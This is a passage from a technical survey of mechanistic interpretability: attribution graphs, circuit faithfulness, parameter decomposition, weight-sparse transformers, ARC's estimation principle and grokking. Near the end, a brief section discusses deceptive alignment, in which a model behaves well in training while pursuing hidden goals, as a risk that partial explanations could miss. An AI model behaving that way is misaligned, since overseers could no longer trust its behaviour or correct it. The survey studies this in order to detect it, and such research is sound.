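The OR circuit looks better under zero ablation, but the other two ablation methods show no difference. Seth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, which found that changing the ablation method could even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Faithfulness scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same ablation method.

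### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and whole MLP layers are large units that may do many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead built circuits from learned features, and traced the computation for one prompt at a time rather than looking for a circuit that serves a whole task.

Their method replaces MLP layers with transcoders, which learn to produce a layer's output from its input using only a few active features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer:

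ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + D(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation of layer ℓ's MLP output, a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, and each D is a table of learned weights.

Replacing the network's MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement made the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. Small errors also build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues make a further version for each prompt they study. They add error terms equal to the difference between the original MLP outputs and the transcoder's, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

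This local replacement model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the two work in the same way, because the error terms guarantee it. What the researchers gain is that features now affect one another linearly. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. Adding up the influences on t gives its value before its own activation rule. The resulting attribution graph connects the words of the prompt to the prediction through features and error terms. It can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which costs them about 20% of the behaviour it explains. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

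### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote naming a capital city. Both routes lead to features that promote saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so the two-step route is not the only one.

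The researchers tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

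Lindsey and colleagues then took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the tests because the two-step account predicts that particular answer. The researchers had also chosen their labels and groups before they saw any intervention results.

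The interventions are still less exact than the graph. To inhibit features, Lindsey and colleagues set them to negative multiples of their usual values, which is a larger change than switching them off. They also chose how strongly to activate the replacement features, and those for places that aren't US states sometimes needed stronger activation. Some agreement between the graph and the effects on other features is automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

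Results on addition were less consistent. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku calculates the last digit along one path and estimates the size of the answer along others. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

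The addition example also showed how easily people mislabel features. From ordinary text examples, the researchers thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they tested it on every two-digit addition problem, it responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could test every case only because two-digit addition has so few possible inputs.

### Explaining attention

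Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in these cases the graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

The most serious gap is that the method doesn't explain attention patterns. It holds them fixed, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph links the first "Sally" to the answer but leaves out how the model found the right word to copy, which is the interesting part of the computation.

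Kamath and colleagues extended the method to fill this gap. Before normalisation, a head's attention score depends on the residual streams at the two positions, x_q and x_k, through a fixed table of weights W:

score = x_q · W x_k

If each stream is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus some terms for biases and errors. The largest terms show which pairs contributed most to the head's attention. At the second "Aunt", the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from these heads' attention calculation, the model gave other plausible names for an aunt.

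Kamath and colleagues also studied a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The relevant heads attended to an option carrying a feature for correct answers, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. However, error terms hid much of how the model had recognised the correct answer. To identify the heads responsible for each edge, they replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. As a result, influences through MLP layers were no longer linear and may hold only for that prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other words.

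### Errors, silent features and borrowed mechanisms

Error terms can dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Graphs also normally show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the features for declining are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but a researcher has to suspect that inactive features matter before choosing that comparison.

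The replacement model may also work differently from the original even when it predicts the activations well. For a question about the capital of Denmark, a graph made with single-layer transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the graph misrepresents that process.

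To measure this problem more generally, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the local replacement and the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers. They also compared the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another with the results of ablation, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs therefore seem to be a good source of hypotheses, especially about nearby effects, but each important step still needs an experiment on the original model.

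### Later versions

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let researchers make attribution graphs for openly available models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses that public software to study whether models plan words ahead, keeping up to 7,500 of the most influential features in each graph.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improves the replacement itself by letting a transcoder divide its limited number of active features between layers as needed. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output comes from the words of the prompt rather than from error terms. On 100 prompts, this transcoder scored 0.617, compared with 0.577 for single-layer transcoders with the same number of active features. The gain is modest, and a substantial part of the influence still comes from errors.

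*ADAG* (2026) traces influence between the model's own MLP neurons, so it doesn't require training transcoders. It builds on evidence from Arora and colleagues that neurons can support sparse circuits. It also groups the neurons and describes the groups automatically. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups transcoder features automatically. These methods save a lot of work, but features grouped together on one prompt may play different roles on another.

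*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text, though experts still produce the final circuits by hand. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in many steps. Each graph explains a single feature at one position and one step, so explaining a whole image would take a great many graphs.

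### When a dataset mixes mechanisms

A graph for one prompt may not apply to the next, but a circuit for a whole task has the opposite problem. Automated methods usually average each edge's score over a dataset and return one circuit, which assumes that the network handles every example in the same way. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is false. They measured faithfulness as

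(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct answer, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and a score below 0 means that it does worse than no circuit at all.

One experiment used EAP-IG to find two circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, one for addition and one for tracking which object is in which box. It then found a third circuit using an equal mixture of the two tasks. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

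| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the first two circuits fails on the other's task, so the model appears to use different mechanisms. But the mixed dataset produced a single circuit that does well on both tasks. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, and 28% from both. A researcher could not tell from its faithfulness scores that it combines two mechanisms.

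A circuit found on one variant of a task can fail on another variant of the same task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models, including the GPT-2 name-completion pairs. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the circuits did, and in 7, neither did. For example, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position in Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.27 on the eighth.

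Transfer in only one direction is hard to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may merely overlap. The limit of 5% may also cause some failures by cutting edges that matter little for one variant and more for another. The seven pairs with no transfer are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms, and even their circuits had a fair number of edges in common. (Whether different circuits can be rival explanations of the same behaviour is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

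Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before looking for circuits. They calculate how much each edge contributes to each example, group examples with similar patterns, and find a circuit for each group. When they mixed examples from different tasks, each group contained examples from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in all seven pairs with no transfer. In four of these pairs, each variant clearly had its own circuit, while random grouping showed a boundary in only two.

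For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers also told the method how many groups to make within each task, which they knew only because they had created the variants themselves. With an ordinary dataset, nobody knows the right number in advance, and a person still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

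## How much of a whole network can be accounted for at once?

To account for a whole network, explanations of its parts have to combine into an explanation of everything it computes. A circuit covers only one task and a feature only one property, so a researcher who had collected thousands of each would still not know how they interact on inputs that nobody has examined. Cammarata claims that most neurons have one readable meaning, but knowing that would not be enough either.

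*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) gives an extreme example of explanations that don't combine into an account of the whole network. A researcher could invent a separate component for every training input and build each one to reproduce the network's output on that input alone. Each explanation would be perfectly accurate, but together they would only be a lookup table. They wouldn't predict the network's output on new inputs, and the researcher could write them without looking inside the network.

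The paper's remedy is to require that explanations combine. If the parts in a set S₁ account for the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ account for the output on x₂, then a network built from both sets should still give the right output on both:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂)

The lookup table fails this test, because the component made for x₂ interferes with the output on x₁.

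### Splitting weights instead of activations

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are trained on activations, which depend on the inputs a researcher runs. Their architecture also differs from that of the network they describe, so they may compute the same result in a different way. Braun and colleagues instead split up the network's weights, which are the same for every input. Any combination of the resulting pieces is a network with the original architecture.

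The pieces are as simple as possible. Each weight matrix W, the table of weights that connects one set of activations to the next, becomes a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

A rank-one subcomponent measures how strongly one direction v is present in the incoming activations and adds that amount of another direction u to the output. Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the subcomponents don't account for. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

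In the not-both network for XOR, both hidden neurons have a weight of 1 on each input. This table of four 1s is already rank-one, since it computes a + b and sends the result to both neurons. The one-alone network's table is also rank-one, but it computes a − b and sends that value to one neuron and its negative to the other. We can see this contrast in the weights without running either network.

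However, even a table of four 1s can be split in several ways. It could stay whole, or be split into one piece per hidden neuron or one piece per input. A method needs a basis for choosing among these.

### How adversarial parameter decomposition chooses the pieces

Braun and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It trains the subcomponents together with a second network, which estimates how important each one is at each token position. An importance g of 0 means that a researcher should be able to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output. An importance of 1 means that it has to stay. To test these estimates, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between its importance and 1:

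W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with gᵢ ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1

It then compares the altered network's predictions q with the original predictions p, using the KL divergence:

D = Σ p(token) log(p(token) / q(token))

This is zero when the predictions are identical, and large when the altered network gives little probability to tokens that the original expected.

The output has to stay the same under every permitted combination of changes, which is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose we split the not-both network's table by hidden neuron and run the input (1, 1), for which the correct output is 0. If we remove both pieces, both neurons turn off and the output is still 0, so neither piece seems necessary. But if we remove only the AND piece, the output becomes 1. The AND piece therefore has to stay, and as long as it does, changing the OR piece doesn't affect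 the output.

Thousands of subcomponents have too many combinations to test them all, so the method tries some values of m at random and searches for others that do the most damage. Its training loss has five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover weights | A large Δ | The subcomponents should add up to the real weights |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random values of m | Unimportant subcomponents should be removable |
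| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst values the search finds | Random trials may miss harmful combinations |
| Importance | High importance values | Each input should need few subcomponents |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that many inputs need | Separate mechanisms should not share a subcomponent |

The XOR table shows why the last term is necessary. If the table stays whole, the network needs it on three of the four inputs. These include (1, 1), where removing the table completely does no harm but halving it leaves OR on and AND off. If we split the table by hidden neuron, the network needs the OR piece on two inputs and the AND piece on one. That also makes three uses, so the importance term is the same either way. The frequency term grows slightly faster than the number of uses, so it is lower for two rarely used pieces than for one common piece. Splitting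 the table by input would be worse than either option, because (1, 1) would need both pieces, making four uses.

Braun and colleagues are not confident that this penalty is the best choice. They also assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, so the method would not cleanly decompose a behaviour that used most of the network at once.

### Results on a small language model

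VPD's decomposition of a four-layer language model covers about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. It leaves out the tables that convert tokens into activations and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available in training, only 9,972 remained active. The model needed an average of 205 of them, or 2.1%, at each token position.

Braun and colleagues measure how much of the model's performance the decomposition captures using the ordinary loss and a stricter figure called pretraining compute recovered. This figure is the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the decomposed model's loss. A score of 10% means that the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training.

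| Subcomponents in use (without Δ) | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, at random strengths no lower than their importance | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 3.02 instead of 2.71 means the typical probability given to the correct token falls by about 27%. This is a large decline in terms of training compute, because models make most of their progress early in training and then use a great deal of compute for small improvements. Even a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing about 18% of the compute.

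The 82% in the second row mainly shows that the subcomponents nearly add up to the weights. The last two rows measure the explanation better because they use only what the method marks as necessary, and they recover just 8% to 12%. Braun and colleagues point out that an earlier study recovered 10% after replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. GPT-4 is so much larger that the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

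The adversarial tests were less encouraging. The search could weaken only subcomponents that the method had marked as unimportant, so the output should have changed very little.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

By 160 steps, the altered model gives almost no probability to tokens that the original predicted. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore very important.

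Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition doesn't have to withstand every attack. Circuits that an input doesn't use still produce small, random interference, and an attacker who searches hard enough can combine enough of it to change the output. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but suggest that it should cover the ablations researchers are likely to perform. This standard is sensible for editing a model, but less reassuring for someone who wants the explanations to hold in situations that nobody has thought to test.

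### Six subcomponents or 150

The same problem affects circuits for individual predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Braun and colleagues looked for the subcomponents responsible, first without adversarial search and then with it.

| Circuit | Probability of "her" using the circuit alone | Probability under adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
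| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The smaller circuit is easy to interpret. One path carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and another detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. The circuit also works for "The lady lost". But it predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, which suggests that it leaves out the parts that promote other words. Under adversarial ablation, those parts outweigh the circuit.

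Many published circuits have passed only the easier test, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit at once. Braun and colleagues suspect that these circuits also leave out much of the computation. The 150-subcomponent version is still incomplete by their own test, and they did not try to understand all of it. Its graph records only how strongly each part influences the next, which is not enough to calculate the model's output.

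The decomposition was more informative about attention, which transcoders leave unexplained. In the second layer, several heads attend to recent tokens. Braun and colleagues traced this to one pair of subcomponents spread across the heads, and removing the pair's contribution eliminated most of this attention. A researcher studying one head at a time would have seen several similar mechanisms instead of one.

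The researchers also tried editing the model. According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, if the subcomponents are real mechanisms, changing one should have a precise and predictable effect. The researchers rewrote a subcomponent that detects the eyes of an emoticon, and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them.

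### Comparison with transcoders

When Braun and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting the parts. However, VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce the activations at each layer. When both were trained on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its performance depended less on the choice of objective than the transcoders' did.

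The researchers also asked a language model to pick out the one input that did not activate a given part from among several that did. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, once they ignored importances below 0.1.

The strongest result in VPD's favour concerns feature splitting. When the researchers trained it with between half and four times the original number of available subcomponents, it used about the same number each time. Transcoders used more features when they had more available. The number of parts VPD finds therefore seems to reflect something about the model, not just a setting the researchers chose.

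### Fifty million pairs

The subcomponents also interact, in far more combinations than anyone could study one by one. The 9,972 subcomponents of this very small language model form 49,715,406 pairs (n(n − 1)/2 for n parts) and about 165 billion groups of three. A researcher who spent one minute on each pair, for 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 400 years to study the pairs alone.

Most of these pairs probably don't matter. At an average token position, the 205 necessary subcomponents make only about 21,000 pairs, and in many of those pairs neither subcomponent directly affects the other. Braun and colleagues report early evidence that subcomponents in MLP layers interact more simply than they might have. But researchers can't tell in advance which pairs are safe to ignore.

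### Networks trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to train networks that have fewer connections to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

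The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second.

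In another task, the model must close a list with either one bracket or two. Its circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. A long list dilutes this average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a mistake that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

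Even here, the circuits are only a small part of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. The remaining connections presumably serve other behaviours, which the researchers did not explain.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, approached this gap by studying individual weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

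recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only where the rule applies. A second test restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passed if the first score was at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applied would recover everything without explaining anything.

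The paper's main result is that 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, depending on how strict the test is.

| Model | Rule tested on the text used to write it | Tested on new text | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
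| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover a sample of non-zero weights in MLP layers. Sparse models did better on every test, and the relative gap widened as the tests became stricter. The rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Some weights may have failed only because the rules could refer to nearby tokens but not to meanings.

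More importantly, the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model detects numbers, and most of its nine input weights respond to particular kinds of numbers, such as those with one or three digits. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain what the model does with the numbers.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. They found it difficult to keep the sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. As a partial solution, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in one sparse model also changed the dense model's prediction, but Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

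### Predicting average behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, which looks for mechanistic explanations that could reveal dangerous behaviour in AI, has proposed a test of whether an explanation of a network is complete. The test doesn't depend on people understanding the explanation.

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes that, for any network, there should be an explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well by reasoning from the network's structure. With N = 1/ε², the estimate has to meet two conditions:

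time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights. The Center calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. If an estimate based on an explanation is worse than one from sampling, the explanation must leave out some of the network's structure.

In the not-both network, the four inputs are equally common. The OR neuron is on three quarters of the time and the AND neuron one quarter, and the output is 1 when OR is on and AND is off. If we treat the neurons as independent, the estimated average output is 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.5625. The true average is 0.5, and sampling would be more accurate after 64 runs. The estimate is wrong because both neurons receive the same inputs, so AND is never on without OR. Including that fact gives 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5.

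An obvious way to cheat is to write the answer into the explanation. To prevent this, the full version of the principle requires accurate estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for the explanation to list the answers. A remaining weakness is that the Center has no formal definition of reasoning from structure, although it has firm views about what counts.

The potential benefit is greatest for rare events. If a network fails only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, it will fail about once in 10¹⁸ runs, which is too rare to find by sampling. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

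In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that its algorithm could beat sampling on networks with random weights. The calculation is easy for the first layer. If the inputs follow independent standard bell curves, a neuron with weights w receives a sum with a standard deviation of ‖w‖, the length of the list w. After negative values become zero, its average activation is

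‖w‖ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4‖w‖

Later layers are harder because their activations are correlated and no longer follow exact bell curves. The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, carries an approximate distribution from layer to layer and tracks the simplest departures from a bell curve.

For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, it could also estimate some probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. It often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for hardware. Its performance also gets worse as networks get deeper.

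The bigger limitation is that random networks have not learned anything. Training can create specific, complicated relationships between neurons, and the algorithm ignores these. The Center compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction and hopes to extend it by updating an explanation throughout training. It expects this to be much harder.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that structural reasoning can match any method of estimation if researchers know how training produced the weights. If so, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The paper's result for random networks is only slight evidence for this broad claim.

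### Is partial understanding enough?

Gao and colleagues want to understand networks completely, but they accept that their method can't do this for the most advanced models. They suggest building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that similar circuits appear in larger ones. They also suggest a narrower goal, which is to train a sparse model to explain a dense one only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Braun and colleagues similarly think decomposing a model on a subset of its data could take much less compute.

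The case for partial understanding is strong when the question is limited. Gao and colleagues predicted the bracket mistake without knowing how the rest of the model worked. Someone investigating deception may not need to know how a model handles punctuation, and a complete account of a large model would include a great deal of such unneeded detail.

But to study deception separately, researchers have to know which inputs involve it. They may be able to collect examples they recognise, but not examples of a kind they have never seen. The Alignment Research Center is particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing different goals. Such a model might look harmless on every training input, so a study limited to known examples of bad behaviour could miss those goals. The six-subcomponent circuit for "her" had a similar problem on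 a smaller scale, since it gave the right answer but left out most of what could change it.

A partial explanation can show that a model has a particular mechanism without ruling out others. Anyone who wants assurance that a model will never do something needs to account for the whole network, or at least put a limit on what the unexplained part can do.

Even with enough resources, people may be unable to understand a network completely. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. The Alignment Research Center expects this, and contrasts the "partial, human understanding" most researchers seek with the "full, algorithmic understanding" it wants. Its explanations could be as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard to read. A person would then have to trust the algorithm that uses the explanation, which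 so far works well only for networks much simpler than a trained language model.

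## When has a network's complete rule been recovered?

Researchers are far from explaining a whole language model, but some claim to have fully explained small networks trained on a single task. Such a claim needs a rule that is short enough to state, predicts the network's outputs, and has steps that match what happens inside the network. Suppose a network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. A table of its 12,769 answers would predict every output, but it is too long to count as a rule. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" is short enough, but it describes only the function and not the steps the network uses to compute it. Similarly, we can know that a network computes XOR without knowing whether it uses the not-both or the one-alone algorithm.

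### Adding on a circle

This kind of arithmetic is called modular addition. Clocks use it, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer the others. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

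The finished network places each number on a circle. With p possible numbers, a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The frequency k is the number of times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 winds around the circle. The network represents a by the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

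sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

To score each possible answer c, it compares this new point with the point for c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

When p is prime, this equals 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the correct remainder. The network doesn't need a separate step for taking the remainder, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point. Apart from a constant multiplying each term, the final score is a sum over several frequencies:

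score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For example, take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2.

| Answer c | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the closest wrong answers score 0.62. Adding a second widens the gap between them and the correct answer, because different wrong answers come close at different frequencies. Adding frequencies matters much more when p is 113, since the closest wrong answers then score 0.998 at any single frequency.

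### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights first. The table that converts numbers into activations made significant use of only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies.

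The activations matched the formulas too. Along each of the ten directions, a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations. The identity for the cosine also requires the two products to have equal and opposite weights, and at one frequency the measured weights were 44.6 and −43.6. The sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

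The researchers then ablated parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The original loss was only 0.00000024, so this improvement was small in absolute terms, but it suggests that the rule omits mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

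The match is close but not exact. A formula using a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged, but the other 79 neurons kept their real activations in this test.

Knowing the rule also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes, but accuracy on new pairs improved suddenly only much later, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have thought that the network discovered the method all at once.

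### The clock and the pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a similar network adds in a different way. They called the method described above the "clock". It requires multiplication, which attention can do in a standard transformer. They also trained a version with fixed attention, which can only average the two inputs, and found the other method, which they called the "pizza".

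The pizza starts with the same points on a circle but takes the midpoint between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of that line depends on a + b. All pairs with the same answer fall on the same line, so the circle divides into slices like a pizza. The neurons then convert the midpoint into scores:

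score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. For p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (5, 4) and (6, 3) both have the answer 2, but the two methods differ in how they score them.

| Inputs | Clock: correct answer | Clock: nearest rivals | Pizza: correct answer | Pizza: nearest rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
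| 6 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The pizza algorithm barely separates the answers when the inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre.

Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with fixed attention. When they kept only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles, each of which places different pairs of inputs opposite each other, its accuracy was 91.4%. The standard transformer got every answer right with three circles.

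They also compared the two formulas on the network with fixed attention, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A researcher who had never thought of the pizza formula might have accepted 75% and attributed the rest to noise.

### One algorithm or two

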